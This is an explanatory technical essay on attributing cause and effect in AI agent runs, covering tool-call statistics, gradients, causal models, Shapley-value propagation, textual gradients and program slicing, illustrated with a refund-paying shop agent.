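# Tracing Cause and Effect Through the Tools, Code and Documents That AI Agents Use

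## Agents as mixtures of model calls and ordinary software

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works on a task by calling other software. The model reads a request and writes a command, an ordinary program runs it, the model reads the result, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer. The program may be a code interpreter, a search engine, a company database or a live website. In *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the software around the model its harness, meaning the tools, sandboxes, memory, permission checks and execution loop that let a text predictor finish a long job.

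Researchers who study cause and effect in agents try to find out which parts of this activity led to a given action. People need to know this when an agent pays out money it should have kept, deletes the wrong file, or reaches a correct result from a bad source. Researchers can study the model alone with methods that work on its internal numbers, but those methods no longer apply once the model hands text to a program. From there, they need program analysis to work out what a piece of code can do, and causal theory to work out what follows from changing one part of a system. The difficulty is in combining these methods across a single *agent run*, which is the complete sequence of model calls, tool calls and results from the user's request to the outcome.

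### A refund as a worked example

A shop's agent receives a complaint about a late parcel. The model writes a query for the order, and the shop's database returns a price of 200 and a delay of 6 days. The model then searches the shop's documents and retrieves the refund policy, which grants refunds for parcels at least 5 days late. Next, it runs a short function that returns 10 percent of the price, which is 20. With all of this text in its context, the model decides whether to pay the refund. Suppose it pays the 20.

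One can draw the run as a graph, with a node for each step and an arrow wherever one step feeds another. The order record feeds the function, which needs the price. The order record, the policy and the function's result all feed the decision, which feeds the payment. Ordinary code has few incoming arrows, each easy to justify, but a model call has many, because the model reads its whole context each time and any word in it might matter. Even the price reaches the function only because the model copied it into the call, while the policy text was also in its context.

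*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on recording agent behaviour and represents a run as a graph of this sort. It uses separate nodes for content (a retrieved document, a tool's output) and for events (a retrieval, a tool invocation), and gives each arrow a type. It also distinguishes influence from support. If the shop's search had returned last year's policy, since withdrawn, that document would have caused the payment without giving any valid reason for it. Causal tracing is about influence, so it would correctly identify the outdated document as a cause, but it would not establish whether the payment was justified.

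### Four kinds of non-neural node

A *non-neural node* is a step computed by something other than a neural network. These steps differ in how much an investigator can read and how much an investigator can restore to its earlier state.

Anyone who reads the refund function's source code can see that the price affects the result and the customer's name does not. The function always returns the same output for the same input, as most such code does unless it uses a clock, a random-number generator or a file. Analysts can also work out a program's path condition, which specifies exactly which inputs send it down a given branch.

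A database query is readable too, and the query language has a defined meaning, but the result also depends on the rows in the database. If a clerk corrects the delivery date overnight, the same query returns a delay of 4 days the next morning. To explain a result, an investigator needs the query and a copy of the rows as they were when the query ran.

A remote service such as a search engine is run by another organisation, so an outsider sees only its inputs and outputs. The ranking code, the index and the cache are hidden, and the operator can change any of them without notice. If the shop rents its document search from a vendor, it may be unable to find out why the old policy ranked above the new one. The service may well contain neural networks, but an investigator without access to them is in the same position as with any other closed software.

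Payment belongs to the last kind, a live environment that keeps the effects of earlier actions. Once the 20 has left the shop's account, the order is marked as refunded, so a second attempt at the same request starts under different conditions. Other people also change live environments, for example by buying the last item in stock or editing the page that the agent is about to read. Even if the source code were fully open, the step would be hard to repeat, because repeating it means restoring the *environment state*, everything outside the model that a tool can read or change. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. Fu and colleagues make a related distinction in their survey between tools that act as functions and tools that interact with an environment.

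A single script can combine these kinds. For example, it can query a database, call a remote service and then write to a customer's account, and the agent's log may record all three steps as one tool call.

### How often agents call tools

The best public figures are for coding agents, which by default save a log of every session to the user's machine. Researchers at the University of Washington's SyFI lab collected these logs from Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes the first edition of the data, and the project's website, SyFI TraceLab, now has a larger edition covering September 2025 to July 2026.

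The larger edition holds 665,453 model calls and 743,819 tool calls. About 86 percent of the model calls led to at least one tool call. Claude Code averaged 6.4 tool calls per user request, and Codex averaged 11.9. The distribution is skewed. In the first edition, Zhu and colleagues reported a mean of 10.8 calls per request but a median of only 2. At least a quarter of requests used no tools, while one in ten involved 30 or more calls. A typical run is therefore short enough to examine by hand, but systematic tracing is needed for the long ones.

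SyFI TraceLab also sorts the calls by what they do. The right-hand column below shows roughly how those categories correspond to the four kinds of node.

| What the call does | Share of calls | Kind of node |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a command | 73.4% | any of the four, depending on the command |
| Writes or edits a file | 10.4% | environment that keeps the change |
| Reads or searches files | 9.3% | environment, read only |
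| Hands work to another agent or task | 1.5% | often further model calls |
| Looks something up on the web or remotely | 1.0% | remote service |
| Other | 4.3% | mixed |

Three tools account for about 85 percent of each agent's calls, according to SyFI TraceLab, and the most used tool in both cases runs shell commands, the typed instructions with which programmers run other programs. SyFI TraceLab found 1,235 distinct programs in those commands. Small utilities for searching and slicing text were among the most common, including grep (10.1 percent of program launches), sed (9.1 percent) and head (6.4 percent). A separate SyFI post, *Breaking Down Bash Commands in TraceLab* (2026), put Python execution at 3.7 percent for Claude Code and 10.0 percent for Codex, and the version-control program Git at 3.6 and 5.9 percent. Much of the activity therefore involves programs with documented and fairly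 simple behaviour, which should make it easier to trace.

A tool call is a coarse unit, though. Claude Code chains several programs together in 84.2 percent of its shell calls and averages 5.6 programs per call, while Codex does so in 28.7 percent and averages 1.5. An investigator who treats each call as one node will miss whatever happens between the programs inside it.

These numbers have several limitations. Database queries have no separate category, so they are counted under commands or "other". The 1.0 percent for web and remote lookup probably understates contact with the outside world, because a shell command can also download a file or push code to a server. Outsiders can't count those cases because TraceLab's maintainers remove the commands' arguments before publication to protect privacy. The data also come from one lab's own daily research and development, according to SyFI's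 *TraceLab* (2026). It is somewhat reassuring that *SWE-chat*, a dataset of open-source developers by Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, has 355,000 tool calls for 63,000 user prompts, or about 5.6 per prompt, which is close to the Claude Code figure. Neither dataset covers agents like the one in the refund example, where queries and changes to customer accounts presumably make up much more of the work.

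In SyFI TraceLab's figures, tool calls that last more than a minute make up 3.4 percent of all tool calls but take 83.6 percent of total tool time. Anyone who reruns agents many times to see what a change does will wait mostly for these few calls to finish.

### Gradients, and where they stop

A neural network is a large arrangement of simple arithmetic. Wolfram describes the standard unit, or neuron, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* It multiplies each incoming value by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's *activation*. Once a model is trained, its weights stay the same between uses, while its activations change with each text it reads.

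A *gradient* measures how much an output moves when something upstream moves by a tiny amount. BlueDot Impact's *How Does AI Learn?* has an example small enough to work through, with two inputs, x and y, and two neurons in the middle:

Output = g × (ax + cy + e) + h × (bx + dy + f) + i

If x rises slightly, the first middle neuron changes by a times that amount, and this changes the output by g times the neuron's change. The second middle neuron changes by b times the rise in x, and this changes the output by h times that neuron's change. The output's sensitivity to x is therefore ga + hb. This is the *chain rule*, which multiplies the sensitivities along each route and adds the results. The same rule applies across the many layers of a language model. Developers use it in training to find how to adjust each weight to reduce error, and researchers can use it afterwards to estimate how strongly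 an input word or activation affected a particular output.

The rule needs a sensitivity at every link, and text passed to a tool doesn't have a useful one. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a sampler then picks one. Suppose the model writes a database query for order 4417. A tiny change to an activation will almost always leave that text unchanged, so the sensitivity is zero. In the rare case where the text does change, it jumps to something else. The database adds to the problem because order 4418 belongs to a different customer, and there is no order halfway between the two.

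The gradient starts again when the model reads the tool's results. A researcher can then compute how the score for "pay" depends on the tokens for 200, 6 and 20, but the network receives these as separate pieces of text. The function calculated the 20 from the 200, and the gradient doesn't cover that code. A researcher who relied on gradients alone might therefore conclude that the price hardly mattered, even though halving it would have halved the refund.

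Some code does have a useful slope. The refund function's slope is 0.1, because each extra unit of price adds 0.1 units to the result. For rules with thresholds, the slope can be misleading. Suppose the shop had written its policy as a line of code that approves payment at 5 or more days late. At 6 days the slope would be zero, since 6.1 days gives the same answer, even though lateness is the only reason for the payment. Detecting the effect of lateness requires a change large enough to cross the threshold.

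There is some evidence that this matters in practice. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a model that maps one input to one output with an agent whose behaviour is a sequence of states, actions and observations (an *observation* is what a tool returns and the model then reads). On an ordinary classification task, standard methods for scoring input features gave stable rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.86. On two agent benchmarks, the same methods could identify general behaviours associated with success, but could not reliably locate what had gone wrong in a particular failed run.

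### Causal terms for an agent run

The usual formalism for questions of this kind is the *structural causal model*. It gives every step an equation, in which the step is a function of earlier steps plus noise. Write D for the days late, T for the policy's threshold, P for the price, R for the function's result, A for the decision (1 for pay, 0 for refuse) and Y for the money paid. The core of the refund run is then:

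- R = 0.1 × P
- A = f(D, T, R, U)
- Y = A × R

The function f stands for the model's behaviour, and U is *exogenous noise*, meaning chance inputs that no recorded step explains. U includes the sampler's random draws for a model call, and server load and timing for a remote service. The refund function has no noise term. If the model follows the policy, A is 1 whenever D is at least T, so this run, with D = 6 and T = 5, gives A = 1 and Y = 20.

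An *intervention* is a deliberate change to one step, made to see what else changes. In the equations, this means replacing one line with a fixed value and leaving the others alone. Setting D to 4 makes the faithful model refuse, so Y falls to 0. If P is set to 100 instead, the model still pays, but only 10. Searching old records for parcels that arrived 4 days late is different, because those orders may also have been cheaper, come with another courier, or had more patient buyers.

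A *counterfactual* describes what would have happened in one particular run if a step had been different and the noise had stayed the same. To see how this differs from an intervention, suppose that the model pays in 95 of 100 tries when it reads "6 days late" and in 10 of 100 when it reads "4 days late". Suppose also that the sampler draws a number between 0 and 1, and the model pays if the number is below the relevant probability. Intervening to change 6 to 4 lowers the chance of payment by 85 percentage points on average. In a run where the draw was 0.50, the change would have stopped the payment, because 0.50 is below 0.95 but above 0.10. In a run where the draw was 0.07, the model would have paid either way. Someone who has only the log of a payment, without the draw, can say only that lateness was decisive with a probability of about 89 percent (85 out of 95).

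*Attribution* is a score or statement of how much one part of the run contributed to a later action or to the outcome. Interventions provide evidence for attribution but don't determine the score. With the faithful model, the payment of 20 falls to zero if D drops to 4, T rises to 7, or P drops to zero. Each change removes the full 20, so the separate effects add up to 60. We therefore need a rule for dividing the credit. A common choice is the Shapley value, which averages each part's effect over the orders in which the parts could be added.

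The scheme can include a live environment by giving its state a new variable at each moment. The account after the payment is then a function of the account before it, the payment, and whatever other people did in between. Any system can be described this way, but it is harder to know the function or hold the noise fixed when the system belongs to someone else.

### The white-box argument

This bears on a case for optimism about AI alignment, the task of getting AI systems to behave as their makers intend. In September 2023 Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher, introduced what she called the white box argument in *AI pause will likely backfire*. She and Quintin Pope developed it that November in the essay "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of human extinction from future AI at about 1 percent. They argue that parents and teachers can influence a child's brain only from outside,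 with rewards, punishments and examples, while developers can read every weight in a neural network and use gradients to decide how to change it. If a network developed a harmful plan, they argue, training would tend to break down the circuitry behind it and put that circuitry to better use. Developers can also control what the model takes in, test it in simulated environments, wipe its memory and run the test again, which makes experiments "perfectly reproducible".

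*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* raised the early objection that having a network's weights is far from understanding them, and criticised the slow pace of interpretability research. Pope replied under the same post that the argument had almost nothing to do with interpretability and was entirely about optimisation. The reply is fair within its limits, because an optimiser can improve a network that nobody understands.

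Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, compared how hard it is to explain the behavior of language models and ordinary software. If a language model reliably writes "apple" after some prompt, it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why it didn't write "banana". If the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, reliably does something odd, the people who maintain it could probably explain why, often within minutes. Byrnes presented this as a safe bet and had no measurements to back it, and large programs do contain bugs that take years to track down. Still, the comparison suggests that adding ordinary code to a model need not make the whole harder to understand, since code like the refund function is far more transparent than any layer of the network that calls it.

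Zhu and colleagues note that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex log tool calls and their results as plain text but encrypt the text of the model's reasoning. Users of these products also have no access to the weights, so they can inspect the tools but not the model, which is the reverse of what "white box" suggests. The argument, however, is about what can be done by developers, who do have the weights.

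The claim about training holds up fairly well when a developer's model works through tools. Reinforcement learning scores a whole run by its outcome and makes the actions in high-scoring runs more likely. It needs gradients through the model's own choices but not through the database or the search engine. In a reply under Byrnes's post, Belrose said that her argument applied wherever developers use some kind of white-box optimisation, by which she meant methods that update the network directly, and reinforcement learning is one of these. It is imprecise, though, because a score for the whole run doesn't show which tool result was responsible for it.

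The claim about reproducible experiments is harder to defend, because wiping the model's memory doesn't reset a search index, a bank balance or a stock level. Byrnes had already objected that experiments are harder to reproduce if the AI keeps learning between them, but he exempted the language models of the time because their weights stay fixed during use. An agent with fixed weights can have the same problem because its surroundings change. Belrose and Pope did specify simulated environments, and their claim may well hold inside a good simulation. A developer can also intercept a tool's result and substitute another before the model reads it, which preserves a good deal of control over the model's input. But a substituted search result is only informative if the real service might have returned it, and when the service is closed, the developer has little besides past results to judge that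 by.

How much of an agent's work a developer can reset is an empirical question, and we can't answer it by counting tool calls. Most of the calls in the TraceLab data run commands or touch files, and a developer can often put those inside a disposable copy of a computer. For the refund agent, the developer could rerun the function exactly, restore the order table from a backup and reuse a saved copy of the policy, but the customer would still have the refund of 20.

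## Theory of combining attribution scores across model calls and code

Suppose an investigator has good scores for each part of a run taken by itself. They measure how much each figure in the context moved the model's decision and how much each input to the refund function moved its result. The investigator now wants a score for the whole run, such as how much of the final payment was due to the late delivery. Combining the existing scores would avoid the many extra executions needed to score the run as a single unit. An outsider may be unable to score the run as a unit at all if a vendor keeps one of the parts closed.

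Gradients join without any loss, however long the series of smooth steps. If a later step converts the refund into another currency at a rate of 0.9, the refund function's slope of 0.1 for price becomes a slope of 0.09 for the final amount. Thresholds are the weak point. Suppose the shop puts its whole policy into one function of the price P and the days late D:

- Refund = 0.1 × P, if D is at least 5
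- Refund = 0, if D is less than 5

The order in the example has a price of 200 and a delay of 6 days. The gradient with respect to lateness is again zero, even though a delay of 4 days would mean no refund. Joining can't fix this, because the chain rule only multiplies the zero by other slopes.

The price gradient is right about small changes, but it doesn't account for the full refund either. An order that cost 100 and arrived on time would earn no refund. This order cost 100 more, so the price gradient accounts for 10 of the 20 refunded. Lateness gets no credit, which leaves the other 10 unattributed.

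### The Shapley value

The Shapley value measures whole changes instead of tiny ones. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a game among its players. To use it on a function, one treats the inputs as players and chooses a *baseline*, a set of input values to compare against. Every input starts at its baseline value and "joins the game" by switching to its actual value. The formula for an input i is:

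Share of i = the average, over all orders of joining, of (result just after i joins − result just before)

With the on-time order as the baseline, the refund function has four cases.

| Inputs at their actual values | Price | Days late | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Price only | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Lateness only | 100 | 6 | 10 |
| Both | 200 | 6 | 20 |

If price comes first, it adds nothing and lateness then adds 20. If lateness comes first, it adds 10 and price adds the other 10. Averaging over the two orders gives 5 to price and 15 to lateness.

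Only this way of dividing credit meets all three conditions listed in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021). The shares must add up to the difference between the actual and baseline results (efficiency). An input that never changes the result must get no credit. If an input always adds more in one game than in another, its share in the first must be at least as large. The gradient violated efficiency because it left half of the refund unexplained.

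The shares divide the difference in refund between the real order and the baseline order, so they depend on the baseline. If the baseline order also cost 200 but arrived 4 days late, lateness gets the full 20. An investigator with no single natural comparison can use several, but Chen and colleagues show that one must compute the shares for each baseline before averaging. Take two baseline orders priced at 100, one on time and one 12 days late. The on-time order gives shares of 5 for price and 15 for lateness, as before. The late order already earned a refund of 10, so price gets the remaining 10 and lateness gets nothing. The shares average 7.5 each. Averaging the two orders first would give an imaginary order 6 days late, as late as the real one, and lateness would get no credit.

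The choice of comparison group affects real explanations too. Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to predict death within 15 years and explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man. His age and sex mattered most when he was compared with the general population. When he was compared with other older men, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less, and physical activity mattered much more.

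The other difficulty is the amount of computation. Each extra input doubles the number of combinations, so 20 inputs have more than a million. Most software therefore samples only some of the combinations, which makes the scores vary between runs.

### Passing shares backwards

Chen, Lundberg and Lee wanted scores for a series of models, in which the output of one is an input to the next. They call their method DeepSHAP. It starts at the last model, divides the final change among that model's inputs, and works backwards. At each join it applies what they call the generalised rescale rule:

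Share of an input = (credit of the intermediate value ÷ change in the intermediate value) × the input's share of that change

In the currency example, the final amount is 18, so the refund starts with a credit of 18. The refund changed by 20 from the baseline, so each unit of change carries a credit of 0.9. Price produced 5 of those units and gets 4.5, while lateness produced 15 and gets 13.5. These credits add up to 18 because the inputs' shares of the change in the refund must add up to 20, and each share is multiplied by 18/20. The same reasoning applies at every earlier join, and Chen and colleagues use it to prove that the total stays correct along the whole series.

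The rule resembles the chain rule, but it uses the average slope between the baseline and the actual input instead of the slope at a single point. It therefore works where gradients fail, as they do for tree models, which make predictions through a series of yes-or-no tests on their inputs, such as whether the balance is above 5,000. A tree model is in effect a large set of nested if-statements, much like the refund policy, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. DeepSHAP uses an existing method to divide credit within each type of model: TreeSHAP for trees, DeepLIFT for neural networks, and the exact formula for linear models.

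Chen and colleagues tested DeepSHAP on applications for loans secured on the applicant's home. They built a tree model to produce a fraud score and a neural network to produce a credit score, then fed both scores into another tree model representing the bank. Explaining only the bank's model showed that both scores mattered a great deal, but an applicant would learn little from that. Passing the attribution back through the earlier models showed, for example, that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account. To check the attribution scores, the researchers set the five highest-scoring inputs to baseline values and measured how much the prediction changed. DeepSHAP did about as well as the best sampling methods and was several orders of magnitude faster.

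The backward pass also suits systems with closed parts. The bank can tell the credit agency how much attribution its score received, and the agency can divide that among its own inputs without revealing its model. A search vendor could in principle do the same for the shop's agent, but both sides would have to use the same baselines and the vendor would have to be willing to help.

### Where joined scores go wrong

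Attribution scores can be divided wrongly among the inputs even when their total is correct. Suppose the shop adds a step that sends any refund above 15 to a manager. The step outputs 1 for the actual order and 0 for the on-time order priced at 100, so the scores must add up to 1. All of this credit goes to the refund, which changed by 20, so each unit of that change is worth 1/20. Price accounts for 5 of those units and lateness for 15, so the rescale rule gives price 1/4 and lateness 3/4.

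We can now score the two steps as one function. The manager sees the order only if both inputs take their actual values, because the refund is 10 with the baseline price and 0 with an on-time delivery. Whichever input is switched to its actual value second therefore accounts for the whole change in the output. Each input is second in one of the two possible orderings, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

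The two answers differ because the rescale rule spreads credit evenly over all 20 units of the refund. Lateness produced most of the units, so it gets most of the credit. But the new step depends on whether the refund crosses 15, and neither input could make it do that alone. In an earlier and shorter version of the work, *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) called passing non-linear shares back in this linear way "clearly an approximation", which they accepted because it was fast and gave correct totals.

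The scores also depend on how the code is divided into functions. Merging the refund function and the manager check into a single function would change the scores from 1/4 and 3/4 to 1/2 and 1/2, even if every output stayed the same. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSHAP may violate *implementation invariance*, the condition that programs with identical behaviour should get identical scores. In an agent's log, the boundaries between steps are often accidental. Claude Code runs several times as many programs per shell call as Codex does, so the same work could get different scores depending on which agent did it.

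Chen and colleagues show that the joined scores equal the Shapley values of the whole series if every step is linear, meaning that its output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Joining is also safe when a linear step follows a threshold, as in the currency conversion. Even then, the joined scores are correct only if the intermediate value changed. Suppose the order cost 200 and the refund rate was 10 percent, while the baseline order cost 100 and the rate was 20 percent. The refund is 20 both times. The rule can't divide by a change of zero, so it sets the ratio to zero and gives neither input any credit. The Shapley values are 15 for the price and −15 for the rate, which cancel in the total.

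An investigator can reduce the error by sorting a step's inputs into groups, computing exact Shapley values for the groups, and using the linear shortcut only within each group. The amount of computation rises exponentially with the number of groups. Chen and colleagues recommend DeepSHAP mainly for debugging and finding leads, and suggest exact methods or simpler models when the stakes are high. An agent seems to be a hard case, because the choice between paying and refusing is a threshold near the end of the run, and all the earlier steps feed into it.

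### What free text lacks

The rescale rule divides by the change in the intermediate value, so that value must be a number wherever one component passes its output to the next. The rule also requires a baseline for every input. The loan models meet both requirements because each passes a numerical score to the next, and any other applicant can serve as the baseline.

Free text has no such numbers, so the search query the model writes in the baseline run can't be subtracted directly from the one it writes in the actual run. Software can convert each query into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and subtract those. But the shop's document search takes words as input, and the point halfway between two embeddings may not correspond to any query that a person or a model could write.

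It has no natural baseline either. For the refund policy, an investigator might choose a blank page, last year's policy, or an unrelated document of the same length. Using a blank page would measure the effect of having a policy at all, while using last year's policy would measure the effect of the revision. The baseline may also change which steps the run contains. A model that receives a blank page might search again, which adds a step with no counterpart in the original run, and it is unclear how to assign credit for that step.

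Prompts with fixed wording are a partial exception. If only the numbers change, the investigator can record the model's probability of paying at many combinations of price and lateness, and treat the model call as a numerical function. The method would still not cover the customer's complaint or the policy text. Instead of combining scores across model calls and code, one can also compute Shapley values over whole steps or tools by rerunning the agent without some of them, as AgentSHAP does for tools.

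### Gradients through random choices

We can get a true derivative across a tool call by differentiating the average result over many runs. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives the general method. A stochastic computation graph has input nodes, which the user sets; deterministic nodes, which compute a fixed function; and stochastic nodes, which draw a value at random with probabilities that depend on the nodes before them. An agent run fits this description fairly well. The refund function is deterministic, and a model call that samples its next token is stochastic.

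Let θ be an adjustable number, such as one of the model's weights, x the random choice, and f(x) the cost or payoff that follows. The *score-function estimator* rests on this identity:

Slope of the average of f(x) = average of [f(x) × slope of log p(x; θ)]

Here p(x; θ) is the probability of the choice, and both slopes are with respect to θ. The identity holds because the slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm. The right-hand side doesn't use the slope of f, so f can jump, and x can be discrete, like a word. Schulman and colleagues contrast this with the *pathwise* estimator, which differentiates f and fails if f is a step function.

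Suppose a model pays a refund of 20 with probability p, currently 0.5. The average payment is 20p, so its slope with respect to p is 20. An investigator who sees only the runs can recover this slope without differentiating the payment system, by multiplying each run's payment by the slope of the log-probability of the model's choice and averaging the results. The log-probability's slope is 1/p = 2 for paying and −1/(1 − p) = −2 for refusing. A run that ends in payment contributes 20 × 2 = 40 and a refusal contributes 0 × −2 = 0. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is 20.

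The method extends to long graphs. Each random choice contributes the slope of its log-probability, multiplied by the sum of the costs it influences. The calculation leaves out costs from earlier in the run and the inner workings of the environment. Schulman and colleagues note that the environment's probabilities need not be known. This is why reinforcement learning can train a model that uses a closed search engine. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) explains that gradient descent with this estimator raises the probability of sampled choices that led to lower costs.

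The drawback is that the estimates are noisy. In the example, each run gives an estimate of either 40 or 0, while the true value is 20. The typical error is still about 2 after 100 runs, and reducing it to 0.2 takes 10,000 runs. Schulman and colleagues observe that the variance tends to grow with the number of dimensions of the random choice, often in proportion. A model that writes thousands of tokens makes thousands of random choices, and the effects of all of them must be estimated from a single reward at the end.

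The usual way to reduce this noise is to subtract a constant from f, which leaves the average slope unchanged. (The field also calls this constant a baseline, but it is unrelated to the comparison order used for Shapley values.) Here, subtracting the average payment of 10 removes the noise entirely, because payment contributes (20 − 10) × 2 = 20 and refusal contributes (0 − 10) × −2 = 20. But if the model paid in 95 percent of runs, subtracting the average of 19 would make a refusal contribute 380 and a payment only about 1, which is far noisier than subtracting nothing. The ideal constant in that case is 1.

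Even a precise estimate describes only how the average result would change if some probability changed slightly. A shop could use it to learn how a slightly less reliable courier would affect its average refund, since more parcels would pass the 5-day threshold. It wouldn't show an investigator how to divide one customer's refund of 20 between the price and the delay.

### Feedback in words

A newer approach has a language model write the feedback. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) treats an AI pipeline as a graph and works backwards through it, as training does in a neural network. For each connection in the graph, a language model receives the input, the output and a criticism of the output, and explains how to improve the input. If a piece of text fed several later steps, TextGrad collects the criticisms from all of them. Another model call then rewrites the text using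 the criticism.

In the refund run, a language model might criticize the last step for basing the payment on a withdrawn policy. Working backward, it might write that the search should have returned only policies now in force, and then that the query should have included a date. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call these comments *textual gradients*, a term they took from earlier work on prompts. The method can work back through code, simulators and search results because a language model can comment on any of them.

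Yuksekgonul and colleagues used it to raise the share of a set of hard programming problems that GPT-4o solved from 23 to 36 percent. Reflexion, an earlier method that also has the model criticise its own code, reached 31 percent. On difficult science questions the gain was smaller, from 51 to 55 percent.

Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan (2024), in *Trace is the Next AutoDiff*, present a system called Trace that records which values each step computed and how later steps used them. Trace extracts the subgraph of this record that links the adjustable pieces to the output, and gives it to a language model together with feedback such as a score or an error message. In a neural network, the message passed back has a fixed size, because a list of slopes contains all the information about later layers that is needed at earlier ones. Cheng and colleagues find that no fixed-size message is enough for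 general programs and general feedback, and that the full subgraph has to be passed back with the feedback.

### Judgements, not derivatives

Yuksekgonul and colleagues present the gradient as a metaphor, and *ToolGrad* (2025), which uses the same idea to generate training data, also states that these are not mathematical gradients. Anyone can test a derivative by changing the input slightly and checking that the output moves by the predicted amount, but a comment such as "the query should include a date" gives no amount to check. Derivatives from separate routes also add together, so a helpful effect can cancel a harmful one, whereas TextGrad puts the comments side by side. A second language model might also write a different comment about the same step. *TextualVerifier* (2025) notes that TextGrad has no way to check its own reasoning. It adds majority voting among further model calls,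 which is still a judgement by models but raised accuracy from 68.2 to 70.4 percent in one setup.

In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how far the metaphor holds. They used textual gradients to improve prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, arithmetic with invented operators, and puzzles about who is lying. They then replaced the correct answers in the training data with wrong ones, which should have made a method that followed real gradients learn the wrong answers and do worse on the test. Scores didn't drop significantly on any of the three tasks, although leaving the answers out altogether did hurt on the liar puzzles in some setups. Ten passes over the same 30 questions also didn't produce the overfitting expected from gradient descent. Asking for a better prompt in a single step usually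 worked as well as the chain of feedback, except on the liar puzzles.

One of the best prompts included the false claim that the liar puzzles always have definite answers. The claim came from a model acting as critic, which had wrongly marked an answer of "unknown" as a mistake. The prompt still raised accuracy because the model solving the puzzles had been giving up too often. Feedback can improve a system even when it is wrong about the cause of the failure, so an improvement doesn't show that the attribution was correct.

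These results are limited because Melcer and colleagues used one model and no tool-using tasks. Their comparisons with 30 trials each had a 79 percent chance of detecting a large effect, and those with 5 trials had only a 12 percent chance, so the experiments could easily have missed a moderate harm from wrong answers. They also tested whether textual gradients improve prompts, not whether they find the right cause.

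Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026) do test that in *TRACE*, which is unrelated to Cheng and colleagues' Trace. Their system looks for the document, prompt or tool description behind an agent's failure. It starts from a user's correction and has a language model read the log backwards to find where the error entered. On 60 synthetic failures with known causes, it picked the right step 72.7 percent of the time (confidence interval 59 to 85 percent). It identified the component type correctly every time for prompts and written procedures, but only two thirds of the time for tools.

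The researchers also compared this single reading with a version closer to TextGrad that judged each step separately. On 10 long logs, the single reading found the cause in four and the step-by-step version in two, a difference that proves little with so few logs. A plausible explanation for it is that once a wrong figure enters a run, every later step that repeats it looks faulty, and a model that sees one step at a time has trouble telling which step introduced the error.

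In a worked example, Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that approved an invoice for 45,000 dollars because its written procedure required extra review only above 50,000. The company had since lowered the limit to 25,000. The system correctly gave the outdated procedure the highest score, 0.85, and gave the other steps 0.15, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05, 0.02 and 0. These scores add up to 1.25, so they can't be Shapley values, which must add up to the change being explained. They are better read as a ranking that also shows the model's confidence.

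Such a judgement can be right even where a derivative misleads. A language model that reads "at least 5 days" and "6 days late" may well identify lateness as the deciding factor, even though the gradient is zero. It is sensible to treat its answer as a hypothesis, and the invoice system does so by having a second model open the files that the first identified as the source of the error. When the fault lay in the knowledge base, the second model had to determine whether the right information was missing or out of date. It chose the right repair in 83 percent of cases after reading the files, compared with 33 percent when it had only the first model's analysis.

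## Program analysis of code and database queries

When a language model guesses which step caused an error, the guess is easiest to check if the step is a program with open source code. An investigator can then work out which inputs affected the result and, often, exactly what the result would have been for other inputs. Take the shop's whole refund policy as a short function in the programming language Python, with numbered lines:

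```
1  def refund(price, days_late, name):
2      greeting = "Dear " + name
3      amount = 0
4      if days_late >= 5:
5          amount = price * 0.1
6      print(greeting)
7      return amount
```

With a price of 200 and a delay of 6 days, it returns 20.

### Slicing

A *program slice* is the part of a program, or of one execution, that can affect a chosen value. *Dynamic slicing* finds the slice for a single execution by working backwards from that value. Suppose an investigator wants to explain the amount returned on line 7. Line 5 was the last line to set that amount, and it used the price. Line 5 ran only because the test on line 4, which used the days late, was true. The slice is therefore lines 4, 5 and 7, and its inputs are the price and the days late. It excludes the customer's name and lines 2 and 6. It also excludes line 3, because line 5 overwrote the zero that line 3 had set.

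A static slice has to cover every possible execution, so it would keep line 3, which sets the result for parcels less than 5 days late. Even so, static slices can be much shorter than the program. In an example from *Large Language Model powered Symbolic Execution* (Li, Meng and Duck, 2025), a small server program has 419 tokens, and the slice for checking whether it always releases a lock after taking it has 81 tokens.

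Slices can include inputs that made no difference. If the shop capped refunds at 15, the price of 200 would still be in the slice, although any price of 150 or more would give the same refund.

A dynamic slice can also leave out the real reason for a result. Suppose the parcel is 4 days late, so the function returns 0. Line 3 sets that value regardless of the delay, so the basic method returns only lines 3 and 7. The slice omits the test on line 4 because it didn't cause any other line to run, but the customer got no refund because that test failed. An extension called relevant slicing fixes this by adding any branch that could have changed the value if it had gone the other way.

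### Taint tracking

*Taint tracking* follows data forwards through a program. The investigator marks some data at its source, and instructions added to the program copy the mark to every value computed from that data as the program runs. Security researchers use it to check whether data from an untrusted file can reach a dangerous operation.

If the investigator marks the price, line 5 passes the mark on to the amount. If the investigator marks the days late, the mark stops at the test on line 4, because the test decides whether line 5 runs but line 5 doesn't use the number of days in its calculation. A standard taint tracker would therefore report that the refund came from the price alone, which is the same mistake that a gradient makes. Programmers call influence that passes through a choice of branch an *implicit flow*.

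A tracker can follow implicit flows by marking everything that a branch controls. But many programs begin with a check that guards all the later work, so a single marked input would soon lead the tracker to mark almost everything.

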